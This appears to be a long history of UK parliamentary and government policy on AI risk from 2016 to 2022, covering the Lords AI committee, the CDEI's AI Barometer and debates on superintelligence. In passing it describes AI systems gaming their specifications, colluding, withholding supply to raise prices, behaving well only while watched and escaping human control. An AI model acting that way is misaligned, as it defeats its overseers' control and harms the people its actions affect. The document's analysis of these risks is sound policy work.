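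The strongest objection to the committee's judgement came from researchers' own forecasts. In the surveys that Owen Cotton-Barratt had cited to MPs in 2016, researchers estimated an even chance of human-level AI by about the middle of the century. In the survey that Beckstead and Ord had reported in 2014, they estimated a small but real chance of an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes these figures can accept that AGI is remote and that biased software is the bigger problem today, but still think it wrong to set AGI aside. Research on controlling such machines could take decades, so a danger that is decades away may need attention now.

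The forecasts were uncertain, as Beckstead and Ord had warned, and the committee could reasonably have given them little weight. But it did not discuss them when it explained why it would concentrate on narrow AI. It said it had tried to build on the Commons report, which had left out Cotton-Barratt's figures even though they were in the published transcript.

The committee had strong reasons to concentrate on present systems. It compared AI to electricity, which began with a few niche uses before almost everything came to depend on it. AI was already sorting emails, detecting card fraud and helping to read X-rays, often without people knowing. Biased data could build existing prejudices into AI systems. A few large companies controlled vast quantities of data, and a London hospital trust's deal with DeepMind over patient records had already caused a scandal. At the BBC, the peers saw software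 that could copy anyone's voice with relative ease.

Parliament could do something about such problems, because the harms were visible and regulators with relevant powers existed. Some of the committee's near-term warnings were also far-sighted. Its report opens with an imagined day on which an MP says that somebody has copied her face into a compromising video, and a scammer imitates a man's writing style to ask his partner for bank details. But the committee could have made all its recommendations on data, bias and health and still added one on long-term risk, such as the regular reports that would have rescued Price's idea in 2016. No recommendation in its two chapters on mitigating risks and shaping AI asks anyone to study or monitor AGI.

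### The AI code and its five principles

Several of the committee's recommendations nevertheless touched on matters that later became part of AI safety policy. One was for a shared ethical code. IBM, Sage, DeepMind and others had begun to write their own principles, but the committee doubted that these would change much in practice. When it asked Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia how the firm ensured its staff followed its principles, he struggled to answer because this was not his "core thinking" as a technologist. Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, thought voluntary measures could not work because people did not agree on what was acceptable.

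The committee still chose a voluntary code, for both companies and public bodies, and suggested five principles as a starting point:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over their data.
4. Every citizen has a right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
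5. Nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings.

The committee wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's planned advisory body, to draw up the code "with a degree of urgency". It suggested that the CDEI or a similar organisation could check whether signatories followed the code, and withdraw its seal of approval from those that did not. The code could later become a basis for law.

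The fifth principle is the one closest to advanced AI risk. It covers deception as well as physical harm, and it has no exception for the armed forces. But it limits only the powers that people give to machines. It would forbid a government to let a weapon choose its own human targets, but it does much less about a misaligned system, which could acquire a dangerous power that nobody had decided to give it. Russell's machine, for example, could cause destruction even though people only asked it for digits of pi. To prevent that kind of harm, developers would need a way to find out what a system will do before they release it.

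The committee went some way towards such a requirement in its chapter on designing AI. It considered it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Deep neural networks often cannot do this, so some uses might have to be delayed until researchers found a solution. The committee was concerned about the people affected by these decisions, and explaining one decision would not prove that a system was safe in general. Even so, the rule put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy the system.

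Ministers replied to the report in June 2018, two months after its publication. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) neither accepted nor rejected the five principles. Ministers said that the committee had highlighted some of the emerging ethical themes around data and AI, and that many of these were not new. They also did not commit the CDEI to writing a code, as it would choose its projects after a public consultation that summer.

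Ministers took a less strict view than the peers on whether AI decisions must be explainable. They agreed that transparency mattered, but thought that too much emphasis on it might deter AI development and that it could be prohibitively difficult to achieve in deep learning. The committee had instead concluded from this difficulty that some uses of deep learning should be delayed.

A dispute over the meaning of "autonomous" also complicated the fifth principle. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, told the peers that this definition was so demanding that it was effectively meaningless. The United States counted any weapon that, once activated, could select and engage targets without further human intervention. The British definition allowed the ministry to say that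 it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, while it worked on systems that other countries would call autonomous.

The committee asked for a panel of military and AI experts to bring the British definition into line with other countries' within eight months. The Ministry of Defence answered that it had "no plans to change the definition". This was the plainest refusal among the replies on risk. It also meant that the fifth principle would have little effect in defence, where the power to hurt and destroy is most obviously a concern.

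### Research grants, regulation and a summit

The recommendation on misuse came from the Cambridge visit. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre told the peers that their colleagues in AI were often naive about how others might use their work, and suggested that around 1% of research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished, although the field generally prefers openness. The committee put this to Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute. He agreed that researchers had a duty to prevent obvious misuse, but preferred guidelines to fixed rules, citing 3D printing, which can produce illegal guns but has also led to medical advances.

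The committee then went further than guidelines, proposing that universities and research councils withhold AI funding until each applicant had shown an awareness of how others might misuse the research and set out the steps they would take to prevent it. This proposal would have changed researchers' behaviour more directly than the committee's others, because it came with a sanction.

The UK Government reported that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, agreed with the recommendation. But UKRI said it would take concerns about AI into account through its existing processes, which already included considering ethical issues in peer review and using a more specific framework for responsible research "where appropriate". This was weaker than the committee's proposal, which would have required every applicant to submit a plan before receiving any money.

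The condition would also not have applied to much of the relevant research. The committee had observed that private companies had replaced governments and universities as the main force in AI. DeepMind, which was trying to build a general-purpose learning machine, was funded by Google and did not depend on British research grants.

The peers and the government agreed on regulation. Some witnesses thought existing law was enough, some wanted action at once, and others favoured a cautious, staged approach. Few of them could say what a new law should contain. Chris Reed, a law professor, thought it impossible to design one regime for all AI. Jerry Fishenden, a specialist in digital government, expected companies to escape the rules by no longer calling their products AI. The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and that each sector's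 regulator was best placed to judge what that sector needed.

This conclusion depends largely on the committee's decision to write about narrow AI. Health regulators can oversee a program that reads scans, and financial regulators can oversee one that approves loans. A machine able to do any intellectual task would concern every regulator, so in practice perhaps none would take responsibility for it. The committee asked the government's new Office for AI to look for gaps between regulators, with the CDEI's help. This was a natural place to raise the problem, but neither the committee nor the government did. Ministers accepted the recommendation and promised a working group to identify where regulation needed to adapt to emerging technologies, along with a £10 million fund to help regulators support innovation.

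The committee's most ambitious idea was a global summit on AI in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies, academics and civil society would attend "on as equal a footing as possible" and develop a common framework for the ethical development and deployment of AI. The committee proposed the summit because it was worried about an arms race. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre had warned that countries might disregard safety and ethics as they competed to build better systems, and in 2017 Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

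The peers thought Britain could not match American or Chinese investment, and called vague talk of "leading" in AI unrealistic. But they believed Britain could bring other countries together because it had strong universities, law firms and diplomats. They did not expect the United States or China to do so. The American administration seemed uninterested, and China showed few signs of wanting to limit the state's use of AI.

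The proposal for a summit specified a place, a deadline and a purpose. The UK Government printed it in full in its reply but did not answer it. Ministers instead wrote that the three new AI bodies would show global leadership, and described their deal with the AI industry, a package of up to £950 million for the sector. The reply did not make clear whether the government had rejected the idea of a summit or never considered it. No summit was held by the end of 2019, and Britain hosted its first global AI summit at Bletchley Park four years later.

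Ministers were similarly evasive about who was in charge. The committee had wanted it to be clear who "around the Cabinet table" was responsible for AI policy. In their joint answer to the six recommendations on leadership, ministers wrote only about the Alan Turing Institute's funding, staff and role in coordination.

### *No Room for Complacency*

Peers debated the report on 19 November 2018. The committee had ceased to exist once it reported, so the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the chamber's committees, checked on progress in *No Room for Complacency*, published in December 2020. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), issued in February, contains a letter from ministers to Lord Clement-Jones and replies to each group of conclusions.

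The peers thought people now broadly agreed that AI should be ethical, and that the task was to make sure developers and users acted accordingly. They asked the CDEI to publish national standards in two parts, one for developing AI and one for using it. These would cover much of the same ground as the code the committee had urgently wanted in 2018. Ministers pointed to existing guidance for the public sector and said they were still considering the CDEI's future functions. Nearly three years after the committee's first request, they had not decided whether the CDEI would do this kind of work.

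The peers also repeated that cross-cutting regulation could not currently deal with the challenges of AI. They now thought that each sector's regulators needed help to do so, and asked the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, to have a training course ready for them by July 2021. The government passed the idea to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, and said that a course might follow once the group had considered what regulators needed.

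The peers were now more specific about responsibility within government, calling for a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy, with a five-year strategy as its first task. The government replied that ministers in the digital and business departments shared responsibility for AI policy while the Cabinet Office looked after the use of AI across government, and it presented this division as an advantage. It was considering a national strategy, which the AI Council, a group of outside advisers, had also recommended. It said it would look at the case for a Cabinet committee along with other questions of governance.

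Britain had accepted NATO's definition of an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to achieve goals within set limits, and may do so unpredictably. A machine no longer had to understand anyone's intent to count as autonomous. But the Ministry of Defence still had no working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and said there was no international standard to align with. The peers had wanted this settled before a planned military AI centre began its work.

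The government's 2021 reply does not discuss long-term risk. Neither the ministers' responses nor the 17 conclusions by peers that the reply reproduces mention AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. One conclusion includes the phrase "over the long term", but there the peers are praising the government for setting up bodies to advise it on AI. The reply also does not mention the summit, which was by then more than a year overdue.

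The reply does cite the Future of Humanity Institute, which had sent Cotton-Barratt to warn MPs about human-level AI in 2016. Ministers used the institute's new survey of where AI researchers wanted to work, in which Britain came second to the United States. Nearly 70% of the US-based researchers surveyed thought visas and immigration were a serious problem for working there, while the figure for Britain was 44%.

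## The new AI bodies and their remits, 2017 to 2021

In 2021 ministers cited the Future of Humanity Institute's work to show that Britain attracted AI researchers. This fitted the main aim of government AI policy since 2017, which was to grow the industry. In January 2017 the government named AI as a major opportunity for Britain in a green paper on industrial strategy, and in March it announced an independent review in its Digital Strategy. The review was led by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the company BenevolentTech. When their proposals came out on 15 October, the UK government (2017) presented them as a way to stay ahead of the competition and spread AI "right across the economy".

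In their review, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, Hall and Pesenti made 18 recommendations, including several on how universities, companies and government could work together and one for an AI Council to coordinate the field. They estimated that AI could add £630 billion to the economy by 2035, according to Workplace Insight's *Harnessing artificial intelligence could release up to £630bn for the UK economy* (2017).

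The government's main response was the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with the industry under its Industrial Strategy. Greg Clark, by then Business Secretary, and Matt Hancock, the Digital Secretary, announced it on 26 April 2018, ten days after the peers published *AI in the UK*. The UK government (2018) valued the deal at almost £1 billion, including almost £300 million of private investment and more than £300 million of newly allocated public money for AI research. The government also promised to fund 1,000 PhDs. More than 50 companies and organisations contributed to the deal.

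The stated purpose of the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2018) was to make Britain "the go-to destination for AI innovation and investment". The government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) reported progress under the Industrial Strategy's five "foundations of productivity" and put the potential gain from AI at £232 billion by 2030. Its list of goals included the safe and ethical use of AI, after skills, leadership and adoption.

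### Three bodies

The deal brought together three new bodies. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the business department shared the Office for AI, while DCMS alone was responsible for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI).

| | Office for AI | AI Council | CDEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2018 | In place by May 2019 | Announced in the November 2017 Budget; first chair from July 2018 |
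| Form | Joint unit of two departments | Committee of outside experts, with the Office for AI as its secretariat | Advisory committee of DCMS, with civil servants as its staff |
| Main task | Carry out the Sector Deal and promote the uptake of AI | Provide leadership and bring together industry, academia and government | Advise on the governance of data and AI |
| Leading figures | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as adviser | Tabitha Goldstaub as chair; Wendy Hall for skills | Roger Taylor as chair |

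The Office for AI's mission was to "drive responsible and innovative uptake" of AI, according to DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government's response to a consultation on the new centre. Both the Office and the AI Council were meant to make the deal work, but accounts differed on which was in charge of it. DCMS said the Office was responsible for overseeing the deal, whereas Out-Law News reported that the AI Council would oversee it and the Office would create and deliver the AI strategy.

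The appointments also reflected this aim. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists Goldstaub as "Business Champion" and Hall, who had co-written the growth review, as "Skills Champion". Hassabis, the adviser to the Office for AI, ran a company that had told peers it was trying to build a general-purpose learning machine. The government therefore had access to one of the people best placed to explain how far off such a machine was and how anyone would control it. But the Office's published mission was to increase the use of AI, and did not include studying either question.

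The CDEI was the only one of the three with an explicit duty to look for risks. Its terms of reference required it to anticipate risks and opportunities, identify good practice, watch for new AI technologies and tell the government where to act. In choosing projects, it had to consider both urgent issues and "longer term challenges". These terms did not exclude AGI, so the CDEI could have studied it without a change to its remit.

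The terms also required the CDEI to balance ethics with innovation and to consider Britain's attractiveness as a place to invest. Some businesses that responded to the consultation thought the plans focused too much on ethics. Charities and academics feared that a body with close links to industry would be unable to challenge bad practice. The government replied that ethics and innovation supported each other. This is plausible for a biased recruitment tool, which is both unfair and poor at selecting candidates. It is less plausible when developers cannot show that their system is safe, because the ethical choice may then be to delay a profitable product.

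The CDEI grew quickly but stayed small. It had three staff in 2018 and 46 in 2021, according to *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), the CDEI's review of its first two years. Its annual budget rose from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22.

### An adviser without legal powers

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was an advisory body that could make recommendations but not enforce the law. Its chair answered to the Digital Secretary and had to agree each year's work programme with the minister. Ministers promised only to reply to its substantive recommendations within six months. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), by contrast, was a regulator. Its *Response to DCMS consultation on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) described the Commissioner as independent of government, responsible for enforcing data protection law and able to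 act against those who broke it.

Most respondents to the consultation did not want another regulator. They thought the CDEI should work with existing regulators to find problems that current law did not cover. But some suggested giving it a power to request information. Without that power, the CDEI depended on what companies chose to share. This mattered for advanced AI risk because the companies building the most capable systems knew the most about them. With the power, the CDEI could have asked those companies what they were building and how they tested it.

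Ministers said at first that the CDEI's lack of statutory status would be temporary. In its June 2018 consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, the government promised to put the body on a statutory footing "as soon as possible". An Act of Parliament would have given it a legal existence that a minister could not end by reorganising a department. Margot James, the digital minister, told MPs in a debate that the CDEI would become "totally independent" once there was parliamentary time for a bill. She believed it would become a world-leading authority only on that basis.

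According to UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, Labour's Liam Byrne criticised the centre's lack of a statutory basis and argued that only writing voluntary codes would not keep old injustices out of new algorithms.

By November 2018 the government was more cautious in its promise to legislate. DCMS wrote that the government still intended to do so, but "at the earliest appropriate opportunity" and if it could secure approvals and time in Parliament. Meanwhile it would use the interim body to test which functions were worth keeping. Most respondents also wanted a trial period before any law. Ministers never introduced the legislation, and the CDEI's two-year review in July 2021 does not mention a statutory footing. The CDEI remained part of a government department, and its minister had to approve its programme.

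The Commons science committee had wanted its proposed Commission on AI to sit outside government. The CDEI took up some of the work intended for that commission, but it was less independent of ministers than the committee had wanted and lacked the long-term remit that Huw Price had asked for.

### What the CDEI chose to study

The consultation on the CDEI's remit lasted 12 weeks and drew more than 100 responses. It gave specialists in advanced AI risk an obvious chance to influence a new public body from the start. The published list of respondents includes DeepMind, Google, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and both parliamentary committees that had studied AI. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk are not listed, but the list is incomplete and leaves out individuals.

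The consultation offered six themes: targeting, fairness, transparency, liability, access to data, and intellectual property. Respondents who wanted immediate action named data monopolies, predictive policing, political campaigning and bias in recruitment. The government's summary of their views does not mention AGI or loss of control. A few people feared that the CDEI's duty to anticipate would lead it to recommend stifling rules against harms that had not yet happened. The government stood by that duty and called it central to the CDEI's role.

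Ministers had by then chosen the CDEI's first two projects themselves. In the autumn 2018 Budget, they commissioned a review of online targeting (the use of personal data to decide what people see online) and a review of bias in algorithmic decisions. The CDEI published the targeting review in February 2020 and the bias review that November.

The bias review examined the risk of biased algorithmic decisions in policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. It warned that an algorithm can obscure who is responsible for a decision, and stressed that an organisation's leaders remain accountable whether a person or a program makes it. The CDEI preferred to strengthen the existing regulators rather than create a single one for AI, as the peers had in 2018. Both positions left a gap for AGI, which falls within no single regulator's remit.

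The targeting review has more in common with later work on AI safety. The CDEI found that nobody could hold the big online platforms to account for the effects of their recommendation systems. It proposed that a regulator have powers to gather information and audit algorithms, and that independent researchers have secure access to data. The CDEI had no such regulatory powers itself. The regulator would focus on how companies ran these systems rather than on particular pieces of content. The CDEI later judged that the government had adopted the spirit of these proposals in its draft Online Safety Bill.

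A recommendation system is also a small-scale example of misalignment. A company designs it to keep people watching, and it may do so by showing them things that make them miserable. Stuart Russell's pi-calculating machine has the same fault on a far larger scale. The CDEI treated the problem as one of personal autonomy, public debate and the power of platforms, which were good reasons for concern in themselves.

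### How the AI Barometer ranked risks

The AI Barometer was the CDEI's most systematic attempt to compare the dangers of AI. The first edition, published in June 2020, covered five sectors and drew on more than 100 experts from industry, universities, government, regulators and civil society (CDEI, 2020).

For each sector, staff compiled a list of roughly 25 risks from published research and interviews. They showed each expert two risks at a time and asked which was more likely to occur within three years and, in a separate survey, which would do more harm. Between 17 and 20 people took part in each sector, and together they made more than 4,700 choices. Software turned the choices into scores from 0 to 100 for likelihood and for impact, and the CDEI multiplied the two scores to rank the risks. The results were then discussed in workshops.

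| Sector | Highest impact | Highest combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Entrenchment of "over-policing" | Loss of privacy in public through facial recognition |
| Financial services | Regulators without enough resources | Algorithmic bias |
| Health and social care | Cyberattacks with greater effects | Cyberattacks with greater effects |
| Digital and social media | Political micro-targeting | Political micro-targeting |
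| Energy and utilities | Cyberattacks with greater effects | Regulators without enough resources |

None of the risks on the five lists concerned AGI, superintelligence or an AI system that resists human control. One category was called "AI Safety", but its examples were unsafe driverless cars, market crashes caused by trading algorithms, facial recognition that fails in poor light, and cyberattacks.

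The method would have given advanced AI risk a low ranking even if somebody had put it on a list. The surveys that Owen Cotton-Barratt had described to MPs put the chance of human-level AI arriving in the 2020s at perhaps 10%, so the three-year limit excluded nearly all of the danger. The experts also had to choose the risk that would take effect sooner if two seemed equally likely.

The scoring also worked against rare disasters. A score showed how often the experts ranked a risk above others, not by how much. A risk would come top for impact whether it could kill millions or was only slightly worse than the rest. A risk that the panel consistently judged the least likely got a likelihood score of 0. The combined ranking multiplied likelihood by impact, so this risk would get 0 even if its impact score was 100, while a risk with 50 on each scale would get 2,500. The CDEI warned that a score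 of 0 did not mean a risk was impossible, but multiplying the scores put such a risk at the bottom of the combined ranking, as though it were.

These were mostly sensible choices for the CDEI's question, which was what policymakers should attend to in the near future. People are better at comparing two risks than at putting a number on one, and the results were fairly consistent, with an average reliability score of 0.77 out of 1. The CDEI was also open about the limits of the exercise, describing the results as perceptions of risk and promising to work on longer-term issues through a new "Futures function" in 2020. Its July 2021 review does not mention this function and lists its priorities for the next year as data sharing, public sector innovation and AI assurance.

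The lists did include some smaller versions of the problem. One risk on the energy list was an AI system, designed to maximise financial return, that holds back electricity at certain times to create a shortage and raise the price. In finance, the risk was that trading algorithms might collude without any firm having planned it. The criminal justice panel ranked insufficient human oversight of automated decisions second for impact, a risk close to the passive loss of control that the House of Lords Library later described. The CDEI could have used these examples to discuss what happens when such systems become much more capable, but it had framed every risk around the present use of AI in one sector.

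The lists also counted underuse of AI as a risk. In its combined ranking, the energy panel placed the loss of public benefits from underusing data and AI third, ahead of digital exclusion. "Lower trust in AI" also counted as a risk, partly because it could discourage people from adopting the technology. Both can do harm, for example if a hospital fails to use a good diagnostic tool. But a body that lists public distrust as a risk has some reason to avoid subjects that might increase it.

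The second edition, published in December 2021, drew on more than 80 experts and covered three new sectors: recruitment, education, and transport and logistics. According to the CDEI's *AI Barometer 2021* (2021), the top risks common to all three were bias, inaccurate tools, a lack of transparency and the failure of consent to give people real control over their data. In a survey the CDEI published alongside it, 78% of businesses that used data-driven technology extensively wanted more legal guidance on data, and 87% wanted free or subsidised legal support.

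### Useful preparation or a distraction?

These bodies arguably prepared the government for 2023. By 2021 the CDEI had a team experienced in policy, public engagement and technical assurance, and it had worked with police forces, local councils, the health service and the Ministry of Defence. It took part in international discussions on AI through the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. It had also advised Britain's data protection, competition and communications regulators to coordinate, and they later set up a joint forum. When ministers became interested in a new danger from AI, they already knew who in Whitehall understood the subject and which regulators to call.

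The work on AI assurance is the best evidence for this view. Assurance means the checks, such as audits and standards, that let outsiders judge whether a system is trustworthy. The CDEI said there was no consensus on how to assess whether an AI system was "fair, safe or otherwise acceptable". Nick Jennings had told MPs much the same about learning systems in 2016, and the Commons committee had recommended nothing about it. It was therefore progress that a public body now had staff working on it. But the CDEI expected the answer to come largely from a new industry of assurance services, which would raise confidence in AI and so encourage its adoption. Auditors are much less help where nobody yet knows how to test for the danger, as with a system that might behave well only while people are watching it.

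The CDEI's surveys of public attitudes were also used to study advanced AI risk, but only after others had made it prominent. A later wave, the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that many people recognised existential risks from AI. It attributed this to the attention the subject had received in the months before.

After five years, the new bodies had given the government people who could write policy on AI, consult the public and advise a police force, but they had not provided technical knowledge of the most capable systems. By June 2023 the Office for AI and the CDEI both belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where Ian Hogarth found one researcher with experience of such models. The government had to recruit from outside to examine the systems themselves.

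Critics can go further and argue that the new remits discouraged officials from working on severe risks. Officials in the Office for AI succeeded by increasing the use of AI. The CDEI's staff needed their minister's agreement for their programme, and the minister's government had promised to make Britain the best place for AI investment. Having a centre for data ethics also made it easy to assume that somebody was dealing with the dangers of AI.

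The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because officials were not moving towards the subject before these bodies existed. In 2016 the business department had shown no wish to take responsibility for the long-term risks of AI. The CDEI's terms of reference would have allowed a study of AGI, but the published summary of the consultation records no request for one. The remits made the subject easy to neglect, but the choice of projects contributed more to its neglect. One modest study would have cost little for a body with 46 staff, and would have given ministers something to read before the subject became urgent.

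All three bodies had closed or changed form by early 2024. The AI Council, which had published a roadmap for a national AI strategy in January 2021, closed in 2023. The Office for AI moved into the new science department that year and then became part of the department's AI policy directorate. In February 2024 the CDEI dropped the word "ethics" from its name and became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

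## MPs and peers who raised superintelligence, 2016 to 2022

None of the new AI bodies had to study AGI, but any MP or peer could raise it with a minister. Martin Rees, the astronomer who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), spoke about it in the Lords on 13 April 2016, while the Commons science committee was still gathering evidence. He spoke in a short debate about jobs, which Lord Borwick, a Conservative, had opened by asking what the government thought of a study by the consultancy Deloitte (Hansard, 2016). The study found that technology had created more jobs than it had destroyed over 144 years.

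Rees talked mostly about work, driverless cars and the low pay of carers. Then he said he would "indulge" himself by looking further ahead. He said some enthusiasts expected an "intelligence explosion", in which machines reach human ability and then create even more intelligent ones. He compared this to a nuclear explosion, which is easier to create than to control. He suggested that a machine might "go rogue" and use the internet to manipulate the outside world.

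He fairly presented the view of sceptics, who thought such worries premature by several decades. But Hansard's *Technology and People* (2016) records his view that the two camps disagreed only about the speed of change, not its direction. He mentioned that some experts wanted guidelines for responsible innovation in AI, like those in biotechnology, but he did not ask the government to write any.

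Baroness Neville-Rolfe replied as a minister in both the business and digital departments. She praised the debate as "unusually long-term" and thanked Rees for adding machine learning, the game of Go and driverless cars to it. She doubted that anyone could foresee much, remarking that bookmakers would be bankrupt if people could see the future clearly. According to Hansard, she did not mention machines escaping control anywhere in her reply.

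On 8 February 2017, peers debated an amendment to the Digital Economy Bill that would have let Ofcom, the communications regulator, evaluate algorithms. Peter Forster, the Bishop of Chester, said the amendment touched on a bigger issue, the effect of increasingly powerful AI on society and its possible use by terrorists. He asked who in government was responsible for these risks: "Where is this owned in the corridors of government?"

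Baroness Buscombe replied for the government that one approach could not suit all algorithms, that companies had a right to protect their intellectual property, and that new data protection rules were coming. She named no minister or department, according to Church in Parliament's *Digital Economy Bill* (2017), and the House dropped the amendment. Forster was not talking about superintelligence, but he asked for someone in government to be accountable for the risk, which Rees had left out.

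### The APPG for Future Generations

In October 2017 Rees gained a group of allies in Parliament, the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. It grew out of a Cambridge student research project in which Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan compared how different countries represent the interests of people not yet born. The students belonged to the Future of Sentience Society, which CSER had helped to create the year before. They chose an APPG because it would give them direct access to politicians and be independent of the government (CSER, 2017).

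The Labour MP Daniel Zeichner became the first chair, and Bambos Charalambous, also Labour, became the vice-chair. The other officers were Rees and the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan. CSER hosted the student-run secretariat. At the inaugural meeting, Simon Beard, who worked on CSER's evidence to the Lords AI committee, used AI as his example of a technology that is hard to regulate. He said its true potential might stay unknown for many years, but people were in a strong position to influence its development now.

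Seventeen other MPs and peers had joined Zeichner by the group's public launch on 22 January 2018, according to CSER (2018). The students wrote in the Huffington Post, as quoted by CSER, that the group would combat short-termism and concentrate on "extreme technological risks".

The group held its second meeting, "How do we make AI safe for humans?", jointly with the APPG on Artificial Intelligence on the evening of 19 July, almost certainly in 2018. APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* gives the year as 2017, but the group did not exist then. CSER's account gives the day as a Thursday, which fits 2018 but not 2017, and one of the speakers posted her statement online in July 2018.

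Rees chaired the event and asked the audience to imagine how people in the twenty-second century would look back on AI. The four speakers who followed disagreed about whether superintelligence was worth worrying about.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had been deputy chief technology officer in Barack Obama's White House, expected AI to remain narrow. He thought machines would overtake people in one field after another, in a series of small shocks, while humans still coordinated the systems and developed new ones. He saw no reason to expect an intelligence explosion. Felten told policymakers that people could lose control by building systems too complex and interconnected to understand or secure, but that machines would not seize it. He was more afraid of people using AI to attack or oppress one another than of machines doing so. He thought governments could experiment with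 solutions and learn from the results, because these problems were still growing slowly.

Joanna Bryson, who researched AI at the University of Bath, doubted an intelligence explosion for a different reason. She argued that intelligence is computation, a physical process that uses time, space and energy. To decide what to do, a system has to search through possible plans, and their number grows very quickly with each added step. If there are 100 possible actions at each step, there are 10,000 possible two-step plans. Bryson (2018) concluded that "omniscience is not a real threat". She thought legislation should mainly keep humans accountable for what their machines do, because this would push companies towards transparency and security.

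Her argument rules out an all-knowing machine, but not one that is much better than people at choosing which plans to examine. AlphaGo, for example, had won without examining every possible sequence of moves.

Nick Bostrom, who spoke next, thought there was a very real chance of a general AI superior to humans within a few decades, and that policymakers should not ignore the danger even if they considered it unlikely. As evidence he pointed to deep learning, which lets a system learn from raw data without people first breaking the problem into parts and writing rules for each. The same method could therefore work on many kinds of problem.

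He then set out three challenges. The first was to find out how to keep very powerful systems doing what their makers intended. He considered it virtually certain that such systems would sooner or later harm humanity if this failed, and he said that research on control received far less money and effort than the stakes justified. The second was to avoid a race between countries for advantage in AI, given how often they had turned new technologies to war. The third was to avoid mistreating AI systems. Nobody had criteria for deciding when a digital mind might deserve moral concern, so people could do great wrong without noticing.

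Bryson had no chance to answer Bostrom at the meeting, so she replied on her blog. He had cited DeepMind's Go programs as a case of explosive progress. She wrote that progress at Go had been steady, and that anyone who plotted it could have predicted the win over humans to within a few months. She also objected to his remark that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years. Engineers had worked on software safety for decades, and she had herself published on safe learning agents in 2002.

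The reply on Go supports Bostrom's argument almost as much as it weakens it. If such regular progress still surprised most specialists, gradual progress gives little assurance that governments will have time to react. Bryson was right about the history of safety engineering. But Bostrom wanted more people to work on systems that keep adapting, and Nick Jennings had told MPs that there was no general method of proof for such systems.

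Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, was the most practical of the four. He thought AI posed many different risks, and he went through four things that a government might try to regulate, as CSER reported:

- **Algorithms.** Regulation was very unlikely to work, because ideas spread.
- **Hardware.** The computers that run AI were "far easier to regulate", because a few countries hold much of the world's computing power. But governments knew very little about what people were using it for, and could not regulate it well until they did.
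- **Data.** This was already a subject of political debate, and most people thought governments could do better.
- **Talent.** Governments already educate and employ people, so this was familiar ground. But they treated AI skills as a matter of industrial growth and paid little attention to risk.

The government could have acted on Avin's point about hardware at once and at low cost by finding out who in Britain had large amounts of computing power and what they used it for. Neither account of the evening mentions a minister or names any parliamentarian present except Rees. The group's early events generally attracted many outside guests but few MPs or peers.

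### The debate of 19 November 2018

Four months later the Lords spent more than three hours debating *AI in the UK*, the report of their own AI committee. Hansard (2018) records 22 speakers, including the minister. Four discussed dangers from machines that might one day match or exceed humans, or escape human control. Four others mentioned such fears mainly to set them aside. The rest kept to more immediate subjects such as health data, skills, investment and jobs.

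The Bishop of Oxford, who had served on the committee, said that conscious machines, killer robots and AGI had kept him awake when he first took up the subject. He now thought them "probably more than a generation away". During the inquiry he had instead lost sleep over the AI already in use, especially in political advertising and employment.

Lord Reid, a former Labour Home Secretary and Defence Secretary, came closest to explaining misalignment. He called AI systems "alien" because their actions come from motivations and circuits that are not human. He warned of "specification gaming", in which a system solves its assigned problem in a way its makers did not intend. He also said it was far harder to express an idea such as the public good in a machine's goals than to make the machine intelligent.

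Reid also proposed a chain of records linking the specification, code and testing of every AI system to a responsible human "parent". Auditors can trace who is responsible for a company's accounts, and investigators can trace the materials in a building, but most software comes with a disclaimer that it may not be fit for any purpose. The records would help a court decide whom to blame after an accident, but they would do less to prevent one, because a company can document its tests perfectly and still not know how its system will behave in a new situation.

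The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, said that a computer asked to solve the problem of paying for end-of-life care might recommend that more people smoke. Citing Dutch research, he said that smokers pay far more in tax than their final illnesses cost, and that they die earlier. He called such a machine sociopathic by definition, since it has no conscience or empathy. He thought that machines were probably already intelligent enough to start "gaming the system themselves", and that this became more likely as people handed over more control to make their lives easier.

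Rees was milder than in 2016. He said that AI might never learn to understand people by watching them, because real life would be too slow for it, but that if it did, its much faster thinking could give it advantages over humans. He noted that AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, had reached its goal years before its makers expected, and that the roboticist Rodney Brooks still regarded the bolder forecasts as science fiction. His one question to the minister was whether robots' earnings could pay for Scandinavian levels of care.

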